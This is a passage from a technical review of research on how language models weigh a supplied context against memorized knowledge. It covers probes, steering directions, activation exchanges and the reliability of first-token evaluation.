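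On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model and 35.0 with Llama, while the best alternatives scored 29.4 and 27.5. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The researchers had developed the method on the same data. On an outside test with mostly altered documents, the Llama version scored −29.1, better than the decoding methods but worse than a method that ignored the document and often abstained. The system's classifier was badly overconfident on this test. On a set of legal questions, where the Qwen model's own knowledge was poor, the system did worse than ordinary prompting. A user also has to estimate the prior π, which cannot supply knowledge that neither source contains.

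They found that when ordinary prompting supplied wrong facts, the Qwen model gave the right answer to only 8.2% of the questions it could answer correctly unaided, even though the instructions allowed it to use its own knowledge. When the model first wrote down what it remembered, the figure rose to 67.0%. In most of these cases, the correct fact was still available but the model had not used it. An answer that matches the context, or an abstention, is therefore poor evidence that the model has no competing answer in memory.

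## Predicting and changing the choice of source from internal activations

It is hard to tell from an answer alone how a model chose between its sources, so several research teams have looked for that choice in the model's activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a few dozen successive layers. At each token's position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer updates in two steps. First, the layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network, whose units are called neurons, transforms the numbers at that position. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into scores for the next token. Researchers can therefore locate a signal by its position in the text and by its layer, which indicates how far the computation at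 that position has gone.

A direction in the residual stream is a fixed list of numbers, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the activation's coordinate along that direction. Most of the studies below look for a direction whose coordinate differs between context answers and memory answers.

### Probes that predict the source

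In 2024, Tighidet and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would come from the context or from memory. They used four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a false fact and then repeated the sentence without its ending, as in "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They labelled each prompt as context or memory according to the model's answer and discarded the prompts that produced a third answer. The best probe used a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B at the last token before the answer, and it was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

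A probe can score well by learning that some kinds of question usually get context answers. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the questions into eight groups, such as geography and religion, and tested each probe on a group it had not seen in training. They also kept similar names out of the training and test sets and used equal numbers of context and memory answers. As a control, they trained probes on the first token of the prompt, before the model has processed the false statement, and these probes performed at chance.

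The probes worked at the false name ("Japan"), before the model had read the question. They may have detected an early sign of the choice. A simpler possible explanation is that they detected how familiar the subject was, which could predict the source because the models gave more memory answers about subjects that appear often in training text. The first-token control doesn't fully exclude this, because the first token of a name like "Harney County" may not identify the subject. The accuracy also depended on which context answers the researchers drew to balance the data, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points in some cases. Tighidet and colleagues describe their result as a correlation.

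### A direction that switches the source

To go beyond correlation, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to follow an instruction either to use a passage or to ignore it. A prompt might say that the capital of France is London, tell the model to ignore this, and ask for the capital. Each question was paired with both instructions, and the pair counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer under each.

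The researchers then copied the outputs of the attention heads from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying them at layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. The answer from the passage became probable only after layer 24, so in this model the instruction seems to have determined which source to use before the later layers retrieved the answer.

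Next, they searched layer 16 for a single direction that carried the instruction. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation, they replaced h with

h − (u · h)u + cu.

The first two terms remove the activation's coordinate along u, and the last term sets it to a chosen value c. The fine-tuned model answered 83% of the pairs correctly when the instruction was removed from the prompt and c was set to 6 for context and −6 for memory. It answered 95% correctly with the written instruction and no intervention.

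The same direction also worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, which had no training on the task, so it wasn't just a product of the fine-tuning. That model reached 73%, well above its score with written instructions. But the researchers had found the direction by contrasting explicit instructions, and they set the coordinate themselves. Their result shows that the coordinate can determine which source the model uses. It doesn't show whether the coordinate does so when a user supplies a contradictory document without saying what to do with it.

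*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested a much smaller part of the network, the entropy neurons. These neurons change how spread out the next-token distribution is but have little effect on how the tokens rank. The researchers suspected that they restrain a model from copying its context. They identified a few entropy neurons in the last layer of each model (12 in Phi-1.5) and fixed each one at its average activation. For comparison, they did the same to 100 random sets of other neurons.

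The table shows how often an answer changed to the context answer, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | Memory answers that became context answers | Other answers that became context answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

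The paper concludes that entropy neurons hold back context copying, and the right-hand column supports this in four of the five models. The evidence that they prevent memory answers from turning into context answers is much weaker. In three models, fixing the entropy neurons caused fewer of these changes than fixing random neurons did. Fixing the entropy neurons also changed the source for at most 1% of prompts in any model. Setting the same neurons in Llama to unusually high values changed the source for 99.5% of prompts, but such a drastic intervention may simply have disrupted the model.

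### A memory answer copied from the passage

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied the attention heads that bring each answer to the final position. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1,200 heads, and asked for the capitals of countries after a sentence that named the wrong city. Some heads in the middle and later layers mostly contributed the remembered capital, which the researchers called memory heads. Others, which they called context heads, mostly contributed the city named in the sentence.

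Removing the heads that worked against memory raised GPT-2 XL's share of memory answers from 59.2% to 97.9%, and removing those that worked against context raised its share of context answers from 40.8% to 68.9%. Removing heads selected using questions about capitals also shifted the answers to questions about official languages, countries and continents, though usually by less.

The labels "memory head" and "context head" may not be fixed. *Memory vs. Context?* cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which the two kinds of head could exchange roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. A head that retrieves memory for one prompt may therefore help copy the context for another.

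The most important result for interpreting answer tokens comes from a variation with two sentences, the first agreeing with the model's memory and the second contradicting it, as in "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is Rome." GPT-2 XL gave the answer that agreed with its memory 97.6% of the time. A test that compared these answers with the model's unaided answers would record almost complete reliance on memory.

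To find out where "Paris" came from, Jin and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to chosen words, a few layers at a time, and measured the change in the answer's probability. They had already done this with only the false sentence in the prompt, in cases where the model still answered from memory. Blocking the country's name in that sentence made the memory answer less probable, which suggests that the model was using the name to recall the capital. Blocking the false capital made the memory answer more probable. When the prompt included a sentence stating the correct capital, the model copied the answer from that sentence instead of retrieving it through the country's name.

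The first token can therefore match the model's memory even though the model copied it from the context. Memory may still have influenced which sentence the model copied, because the two sentences had the same form and the model strongly preferred the one that agreed with memory. That sentence also came first, so the order may explain the preference. Both memory and context could have contributed to the answer, with memory determining which sentence the model copied and that sentence supplying the word.

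### Stated authority and the exchange of activations

Shih and colleagues used their prompts about purple grass to study how a claim's stated authority affects the choice of source. Qwen2.5 7B followed the claim in about 90% of the high-authority prompts ("definitely") and 14% of the low-authority ones (an unverified rumour).

They looked for an authority direction using prompts in which the claim was true, so that context and memory supported the same colour. They subtracted the average activation for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority prompts. Because the correct answer was the same in both groups, the difference could not simply reflect which source had determined the model's answer.

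Adding four times this difference to the low-authority conflict prompts raised the share of context answers from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference from the high-authority prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%. A random change of the same size had a much smaller effect. In 76% of cases, the direction boosted the colour asserted in the prompt more than any of the other 11 candidate colours.

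Directions learned from other signs of authority, such as a credible source, cited evidence or a consensus, had similar effects. A speaker's confidence was an exception, as changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" moved Qwen's share of context answers by only about one percentage point.

These steering results have the same limitation as those of Minder and colleagues. Adding four times the average difference changes the activation much more than the wording normally does. A model may respond to a change that large even if the smaller, natural differences along that direction don't affect its answers.

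#### Exchanging natural values

Shih and colleagues therefore exchanged values that the model had produced itself. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in authority and swapped their coordinates along the authority direction, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. If s is the direction, scaled to length 1, and z is a prompt's coordinate along it, the new activation for the low-authority prompt is

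h(low) + [z(high) − z(low)] × s.

They did the same in reverse for the high-authority prompt. In both cases they repeated the exchange at eight layers because exchanging at a single layer had less effect.

Gap closure measures the effect of the exchange by adding the rise in context answers among the low-authority prompts to the fall among the high-authority prompts, then dividing the total by the original difference between the two groups. The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo-2 7B. If the shares of context answers start at 90% and 14%, closing 68% of the gap reduces the difference from 76 points to about 24.

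If each group fully adopted the other's behaviour, the gap closure would be 200%, because the measure counts both changes in full. On average, each exchange therefore moved its prompts about a third of the way to the other group's behaviour in Qwen and about 15% of the way in OLMo. The paper's summary, that the exchange reproduces 30% to 68% of the shift, makes the effect on a single prompt sound about twice as large as it was.

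The controls were most convincing in Qwen. Exchanging coordinates along random directions had almost no effect in any of the models. In a harder test, which used directions along which the activations naturally varied, the authority direction had 18 times the effect of the strongest control in Qwen, but only 2.9 times in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. Compared with a second set of matched directions, its effect was 7 times as large in Qwen, 1.2 times as large in Llama and only marginally larger in OLMo. At least in Qwen, natural differences in authority-related activations help to determine which source the model follows.

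The researchers also tried adding up to three more directions in Qwen. With two directions instead of one, the effect on new colour questions roughly doubled. But directions learned from shuffled authority labels did at least as well, so the extra directions affected the answer without being specific to authority.

#### Moving to another task

A general switch between context and memory should work for questions on any subject. Shih and colleagues tested this in Qwen with a second set of questions, about what objects are made of. The table shows how much of the gap the exchange closed when it used directions learned from each set.

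| Questions tested | Directions learned from the same questions | Directions learned from the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 73.6% | 21.4% |
| Materials | 57.4% | 8.5% |

Directions from the other task were much less effective, and on the material questions the colour directions did little better than the strongest control, which closed 4.3% of the gap. The coordinates transferred better, closing 68.4% of the gap when the researchers kept the material directions but inserted coordinates from colour prompts. Shuffling the high- and low-authority labels on these coordinates reduced this to 7.7%. The average coordinate for each level of authority worked as well as individual ones, so the coordinates seem to have transferred little more than whether the authority was high or low.

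### Why a readable signal may not be used

Another experiment by Shih and colleagues, on facts about states and countries, shows most clearly that a probe can find a direction that separates prompts well but has little effect on the model's choice of source. A direction learned from one set of facts separated high-authority from low-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.995 and 1.000. The wording of the claim changed the model's share of context answers by 45 points on one set and 49 on the other. Yet when the researchers exchanged coordinates along the direction learned from the other set, the largest effect at any of the 28 layers was 0.014 for one set and 0.038 for the other.

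For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 after "definitely" and 0 after "rumour", and the later layers use only the second. A probe can read the authority of the claim perfectly from the first number, but changing that number will never change the answer. The model might still respond to authority through the second number. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can read a property of the prompt from many parts of the activation that don't affect the next token.

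The comparison with the colour experiment is not quite fair, because the researchers exchanged coordinates at eight layers there and at only one here. Exchanging them at several layers might have revealed an effect. A second result from the same experiment is not affected by this difference. When the researchers added redundant sentences to the prompt, such as statements that each place was itself, the effect of authority on the answer fell from 45 points to 12 on one set and from 49 to 7 on the other, although the probe could still detect authority almost perfectly.

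The same objection applies to the probes of Tighidet and colleagues. An accuracy of 87% shows that the activations contain information that predicts the source, but the model may not use that information to choose the source. For example, familiarity with the subject could affect the answer through other parts of the network while also changing these activations in a way that a probe can detect.

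### Choosing between two documents

*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) studied a different kind of conflict, between two supplied documents. One might say that Ireland gained independence in 1922 and the other that it did so in 1985. The experiments mainly used a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, which usually could not recall either answer without the documents, so the results concern the choice between documents and do not show how a model weighs context against memory.

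The researchers averaged the activations for answers taken from each document and used the difference between the two averages as a source direction. At layer 13, the coordinate along this direction identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.994. It still identified the chosen document after the researchers swapped the documents, so it wasn't just tracking whether an answer was true or which document the model usually chose.

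That figure comes from an average over the tokens around the answer. The signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response. One likely reason is that the model often begins with words like "The first Pokémon game came out in", which fit both documents, so the first token doesn't yet commit the model to either one. A probe that reads the answer tokens has an easier task because the model has already written part of the answer by then, so the high score is weak evidence that the choice could be detected in advance.

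Steering along the direction changed the answers. Without steering, the model used the second document in 51.5% of 200 test cases. Steering towards that document raised its share to 74.7% of the responses that used one of the two documents, and steering away lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where steering changed which document the model used in only 28 of 960 attempts, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction.

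#### When the preference for a token appears

Assefa and Cho also compared how early in the network the token preference and the source signal appeared. For 30 questions, they converted each layer's activations directly into token scores, which roughly show what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. They then compared the log-probabilities of the first token of each document's answer.

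A preference for one token appeared at a median layer of 4.5. The source signal, measured from a small set of neurons that feed into the source direction, appeared at layer 11. This learned signal therefore seems to reflect an existing preference, although the steering results show that it can still influence the final answer.

Minder and colleagues found the reverse order, with the model settling on a source before the answer became probable. They gave an explicit instruction to a larger, fine-tuned model, so it could choose a source before it had retrieved either answer. The small Qwen model had no instruction to prefer a document, and a slight early advantage for "1922" or "1985" may have grown until it determined the choice. The timing result is provisional because it rests on only 30 questions and an approximate way of reading the early layers, but it suggests that models need not choose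 a source before looking up its answer.

#### Disclosing the conflict

A model that chooses one document does not always tell the user that another contradicts it. Even when instructed to report any conflict, the Qwen model did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses. Some responses that reported a conflict still favoured one document, and 22.4% of all responses left the question open.

The signal for disclosure was in a different place from the signal for source choice. It was strongest at layer 17, just before the response began, and predicted whether the model would mention the conflict with an AUROC of 0.767. Gemma showed a similar separation between the two signals. So the start of the response can contain more information about whether the model will mention a conflict than about which source it will use.

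Assefa and Cho then steered the model in 109 cases where it had ignored the request to report the conflict. Their most effective combination of two directions made it mention the conflict in 46. In one of the 109 cases, the documents gave both 1996 and 1989 as the release date of the first Pokémon game. The model had answered only 1989, but after steering with one direction it reported both dates and said that the context could not resolve the disagreement. A one-sided answer shows which document the model followed, but the lack of a warning is poor evidence that the documents agreed.

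### Steering compared with matched controls

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for a single activation direction that could steer a model's choice between context and memory when the two conflict, across many tasks. They selected questions that a model answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with a false one. They subtracted the average activation with the passage from the average without it, at the last prompt token in a single layer. Adding this direction to the model's activations should favour memory, and subtracting it should favour context.

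On questions with altered passages, adding the direction raised the share of memory answers from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma 2 9B. Subtracting it raised the share of context answers from 49.4% to 55.5% in Llama and from 52.6% to 65.4% in Gemma. Intermediate strengths sometimes produced responses with both answers.

The two sets of prompts differ in whether they include a passage, as well as in their source, so the direction might mainly represent the presence of a passage. Lou and colleagues checked this by learning two more directions in the same way, one from passages that supported the correct answer and one from irrelevant passages. The table shows how many percentage points each direction added to the share of memory answers on four datasets.

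| Dataset | Direction from false passages | Direction from supporting passages | Direction from irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| MacNoise | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| MemoTrap | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| CounterFact | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |

The direction from false passages did best on every dataset, which the paper presents as evidence that this direction represents more than sensitivity to context. But the direction from irrelevant passages, which contained no competing answer, produced about half to four-fifths of the same improvement. The three directions were also very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.875 and 0.899. Much of the apparent switch to memory could therefore be a general reduction in the passage's influence.

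The controls were weaker at steering towards context. On ParaConflict, the direction from false passages raised the share of context answers from 81.7% to 96.5%, but the one from irrelevant passages raised it only to 83.2%. On CounterFact, both control directions lowered the share. Learning the direction from actual conflicts seems to matter more for making a model follow a passage than for making it ignore one.

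Lou and colleagues also applied their direction to tasks without a clear conflict between memory and context, such as answering questions about long conversations and following formatting rules. Most improvements were small. For example, Llama's score on a test of instruction following rose from 33.6% to 35.0%. The model has no remembered answer to override in such tasks, so these gains are more consistent with a general increase in attention to the prompt than with a choice between two facts.

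Steering towards memory also reduced accuracy when there was no conflict. On questions that the model had always answered correctly without a passage, accuracy fell to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset. If the direction only selected memory over context, it should have made no difference when memory was the only source. Steering also failed to change some answers. After a passage that placed the George V Coast in Africa, the model still answered "Africa" even under strong steering towards the correct answer, Antarctica.

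The way a prompt presents information can change a direction's effect. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared prompts that presented information as an AI agent's saved notes with prompts that presented it as ordinary context. A direction learned from the saved-notes prompts reduced the model's reliance on those notes, lowering the log-probability margin by 2.30. The same direction raised the margin by 1.02 when applied to the ordinary-context prompts. A direction learned from the ordinary-context prompts had almost no effect on either kind of prompt.

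*TASK Memory* (2026) argues against using a single direction for a whole prompt, because a saved note can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to the next. Pushing the model towards the context can then make it use an irrelevant note. The paper's method instead decides for each note and question whether to encourage or restrain use of the note.

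## Comparing the first token with the complete answer

Many experiments on probing and steering judge a model by one token or a very short answer. This is reliable only if the first token usually matches the model's complete answer. Multiple-choice tests make this easiest to check because each option has its own letter.

### Letters and written choices

Many multiple-choice evaluations don't generate the model's full answer. They compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the response and record the most probable letter as the model's choice, even if another token is more probable. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "C" 0.02 and "A" 0.01. The evaluation records C, but the model will probably begin with "Sure" and may then choose A.

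*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) measured how often the first token disagrees with the complete answer. It gave six instruction-tuned models the questions in MMLU and told them to reply with a single letter. A trained classifier then identified the option each written response chose. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024) later added Google's Gemma 7B.

| Model | First letter differs from written choice | Accuracy by first letter | Accuracy by written choice |
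|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

The two methods can disagree on a good number of questions even when their accuracy is similar. Mixtral's two scores are 0.4 points apart, but the methods recorded different choices on 9% of the questions.

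Refusals explain part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question in the moral-scenarios category, but comparing its letter probabilities still gave a choice each time. On 414 survey questions about public issues, where refusals were common, its mismatch rate reached 66.2%. The prompt can also affect the first letter more than the written choice. When the instructions included a sample that ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written choices varied much more.

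In other cases, the researchers read the probabilities at the wrong position. The follow-up found that Llama 2 models always began with a space token and that Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Reading the probabilities after those tokens made the recorded choices slightly more stable when the prompt changed, but the written choices remained more stable.

### What a fixed opening changes

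One remedy is to write the start of the response for the model. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, began each response with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the letter probabilities after the colon. They did this because the most probable first token may otherwise not be a letter, or may be a letter used as a word, as in "A possible answer could be C".

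With the opening, the most probable token was a valid letter on 99.3% of MMLU questions for Llama 3.1 8B, up from 9.5%, and on 97.0% for Qwen 2 7B, up from 85.9%. The opening worked less well for Mistral-Nemo 12B, where the share rose from 27.6% to 61.9%, and for Phi-4, where it rose from 10.7% to 41.2%. Even after the words "my answer is", Phi-4's most probable token usually wasn't a valid letter.

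The ranking of the letters can be informative even when the model would not answer with a letter. Without the fixed opening, a letter was rarely Llama 3.1 8B's most probable token, but the most probable of the four letters was correct on 63.1% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Adding the opening raised that figure to 68.4%.

There were exceptions to the improvement, although the paper describes it as consistent across all models and datasets. Gemma 7B's accuracy on a test of moral decisions fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, but an ordinary instruction to answer only with one of the options did nearly as well, at 70.2%.

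Cappelletti and colleagues also compared their method with freely written answers, but only on accuracy. As Mixtral's results show, two methods can score about the same and still disagree on many individual questions. A fixed opening also changes the behaviour under study, because a model that would have refused or hedged now has to continue a sentence that begins an answer.

### Adding up the forms of an answer

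Answers in words raise a problem that letters don't, because one answer can begin in several ways. Yeom and colleagues therefore collect every accepted form of an answer and add up the probabilities of the tokens that begin those forms:

summed probability = sum of P(token) over all first tokens of accepted forms.

The answer forms come from the lists of accepted answers in TriviaQA and NQ-Open, plus variants with different capitalisation and spacing. A typical answer has 12 to 20 possible first tokens.

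In the paper's main example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Three first tokens that fit this answer, "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115), have a total probability of 0.490. (The paper's total is 0.501, presumably because it includes rarer forms.) "Mos", the start of "Moscow", has 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so it picks "Mos" even though the tokens that fit the cathedral are more probable in total. A researcher who saw only that token would conclude that the model favoured Moscow.

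The sum can also overstate support for the correct answer. "C" presumably begins a form such as "Cathedral of Vasily the Blessed", but it could equally begin an unrelated name.

Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models and their base versions on 3,000 questions each. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the summed probability of the correct answer was at least 0.2. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models and divides the failures by whether the model's first token fitted the correct answer.

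| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token did not fit | First token fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2,671 | 466 (17%) | 97 | 369 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2,262 | 589 (26%) | 128 | 461 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 | 539 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
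| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,054 | 577 (28%) | 157 | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

Larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were commitment failures. The threshold of 0.2 is arbitrary. Raising it to 0.4 lowers the rate for Llama 3.1 70B from 47% to 37%, but the rate still increases with model size.

#### The effect of instruction tuning

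The rate also rose from 18% to 40% across the base Llama models, so instruction tuning alone does not explain the increase. Instruction tuning most clearly affected confidence. When the first token did not fit the correct answer, its average probability rose with model size from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Llama models, but only from 0.26 to 0.33 in the base versions. In the Qwen models, it rose from 0.31 to 0.57 with instruction tuning and from 0.27 to 0.31 without.

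Three of the base Qwen3.5 models had commitment-failure rates of 2% or less. These low rates are weak evidence that skipping instruction tuning helps, because the models usually began with line breaks, which gave little information about their answers.

#### How common the Saint Basil pattern is

The paper's abstract attributes commitment failures to probability being spread across several forms of the correct answer. This explanation fits the small and base models better than the large instruction-tuned ones. In the 170 failures of Llama 3.1 70B where the first token did not fit the correct answer, a single form typically held 99% of the correct answer's probability, but the wrong token was more probable.

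Yeom and colleagues also tried grouping variants of the same token and choosing the group with the highest total probability. This corrected 5.7% of such failures in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, but only 2.4%, or about four answers, in the instruction-tuned version. Splitting probability across variants is a flaw in reading single tokens, but it causes few of the errors in large chat models.

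### Wrong answers that start correctly

In about 80% of the commitment failures, the first token matched the correct answer and the model went wrong later, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". For Llama 3.1 70B, this happened in 610 of its 1,659 wrong answers (37%). A test based only on the first token would have counted all 610 as correct.

Yeom and colleagues caution that a high summed probability does not show that the model believed the correct answer. Suppose "Adam" has a probability of 0.60, and that "Levine" follows it with a probability of 0.70 and "Smith" with 0.20. The summed probability for Adam Smith is 0.60, well above the threshold, but the model would write "Adam Smith" only 12% of the time and "Adam Levine" 42% of the time. Words such as "Sir" and "Saint" begin so many names that they give even less information.

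The researchers therefore checked the second token too. In Llama 3.1 70B, 83% of the answers that started correctly and then went wrong still matched an accepted form after two tokens, compared with 59% in the smallest Llama model. The average entropy at the second token in these cases was very low, at 0.10. The researchers conclude that large models commit to a whole phrase at the first token. They may be right, but entropy would also be low if the first two tokens were pieces of one word, because the first piece makes the second nearly certain.

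The scoring also has a problem. The paper's example of an answer that goes wrong after two tokens is "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington". The paper counts a response as wrong if it fails a substring match with the accepted answers. The usual substring match looks for an accepted answer anywhere in the response, so "George Washington Carver" would be counted as correct.

Conversely, "Saint Basil Cathedral" could fail if the list contained only "Saint Basil's Cathedral", and it would then look like an answer that started correctly and went wrong. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.8% here but about 62% in the First-Token Cueing study, where another model graded the answers. The questions and prompts also differed, but a gap this large suggests that strict matching may have counted some correct answers as errors. The figure of 610 is probably too high, but it is unclear by how much.

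### Scoring complete candidates

A researcher can avoid the problem of shared first tokens by scoring each complete answer. The probability of a complete answer is the product

P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × … × P(end, given the whole answer).

The last factor is the probability that the model stops there. Without it, the probability of "George Washington" would also include responses that continue with "Carver". Adding up the products for all accepted forms gives the probability that the model's complete answer is one of them. This handles both Saint Basil, whose name has several forms, and Adam Smith, whose first name is shared.

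However, the product tends to favor short answers, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than one. A common correction averages the log-probabilities of the tokens, but this can create the opposite bias. Suppose "Moscow" is a single token with a probability of 0.30, while "Saint Petersburg" has three tokens with probabilities of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.99. Leaving out the end factor, Moscow has the higher product, 0.30 against 0.16, but Saint Petersburg has the higher average log-probability, −0.61 against −1.20. Saint Petersburg's average is higher because its last two tokens are easy to predict once the model has written "Saint", but that predictability is weak evidence of whether the model would have started with that word.

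This bias could matter in a conflict test. If a passage names Alfred Russel Wallace, a model that has written "Alfred" can copy the rest of the name almost with certainty. Averaging would then favour the context answer over a one-token memory answer such as "Darwin" just because the longer name is easy to copy. This follows from the formula, but no experiment cited here has measured the size of the effect. The product, summed over all accepted forms, is a better measure of which answer the model would write. Choosing candidates with equal numbers of tokens removes most of the remaining bias.

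Yeom and colleagues compared first-token scores with a score for the whole response, using Qwen3.5 9B. The summed first-token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.887, against 0.806 for the average log-probability of all the tokens the model wrote. But only the summed probability uses the list of correct answers. It is fairer to compare the whole-response average with the log-probability of the first written token alone, which scored 0.812, so averaging in the later tokens made almost no difference. These scores measure confidence in the model's own answer, and none compares two complete candidates.

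### Long responses with several sources

Even a perfect score for a complete answer depends on the response containing only one answer. Longer responses usually make several claims, some of which may come from the prompt and others from memory.

In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models between 2 and 50 simple facts from a Wikipedia article and asked them to describe its topic. They split each response into single claims and used a language-inference model to check whether the supplied facts supported each one. With 30 or more facts, the average response was about two-thirds contextual and one-third parametric. For example, one prompt described the Boeing 717 as a twin-engine jet airliner. GPT-4o repeated this and added that the aircraft could carry up to 117 passengers, which was not in the prompt.

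A test that labelled such a response "context" because of how it began would be wrong about roughly a third of its statements. Tao and colleagues labelled a statement "parametric" if the supplied facts did not support it, so this category includes statements the models made up as well as ones they recalled. "Contextual" statements may also have come from memory, since the models could produce much of the same material without the supplied facts. The study therefore shows that responses mix supported and unsupported statements, but it gives only an approximate split between sources.

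#### Where the passage changes the probabilities

The influence of a passage also varies from token to token. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 3 8B's next-token distributions with and without a false passage at every step of its response. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to about 0.69.

| Type of token | Number of tokens | Average divergence |
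|---|---|---|
| Part of the answer | 268 | 0.583 |
| Other names and numbers | 2,461 | 0.108 |
| Function words | 860 | 0.020 |
| Other | 2,123 | 0.114 |

As the paper argues, the passage affected answer tokens far more than other tokens on average. But only 5% of the tokens were part of an answer. Multiplying each group's average divergence by its number of tokens shows that answer tokens account for about 23% of the total divergence, so most of the passage's measured influence was spread in small amounts over the rest of the text. There it probably affected some of the wording and may have affected other facts.

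FIDES uses the divergence and two internal signals to decide how strongly to boost the passage at each token, whereas context-aware decoding applies the same boost throughout. Llama 3 8B followed the false passage in 88.2% of answers with the variable boost and 80.7% with a fixed one. This supports treating tokens differently, although at least one of the paper's figures must be wrong. Yu and colleagues report an average boost of 0.842 for answer tokens, but their formula can give at most 0.774 from the other averages they report. They also used short-answer conflict tests, so the results do not show how conflicts are distributed in a long response.

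### Finding the source of each claim

Suppose a passage credits *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Russel Wallace, and a model writes, "The book appeared in 1859. Its author, Alfred Russel Wallace, was born in Wales." If the passage gives neither the date nor the birthplace, those came from memory and the author came from the passage. The first token, "The", is not evidence of either source. The evidence to examine is at the tokens where the model could have made a different claim, which are the date, "Alfred" and "Wales".

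Wallace's birthplace came from the model's parameters, but the model mentioned him only because of the passage, so different tests would label this claim differently. A comparison like the one in FIDES removes the passage but keeps the response written so far. Because that response already names Wallace, "Wales" would be likely with or without the passage, and the claim would look parametric. If a researcher instead changed the author in the passage to Charles Dickens and had the model start again, it might write "Portsmouth", and the claim would look contextual.

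The token where an answer begins is hard to find automatically. Yeom and colleagues had Qwen3.5 9B answer 500 questions in full sentences and marked where each answer began. The highest-entropy token was at that position in only 20% of the responses, and within one token of it in 32%. For the wrong answers, the paper's main text reports that the summed probability of the correct answer averaged 0.77 at that position, but an appendix describes it as close to zero throughout.

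#### Changing one value at a time

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave six models factual questions with five retrieved passages each, and the models wrote answers with citations. To test individual claims, they chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. As in the substitution test of Longpre and colleagues, they replaced it in the passages with a false one. They then asked the question again and labelled the claim contextual or parametric according to which number the model gave.

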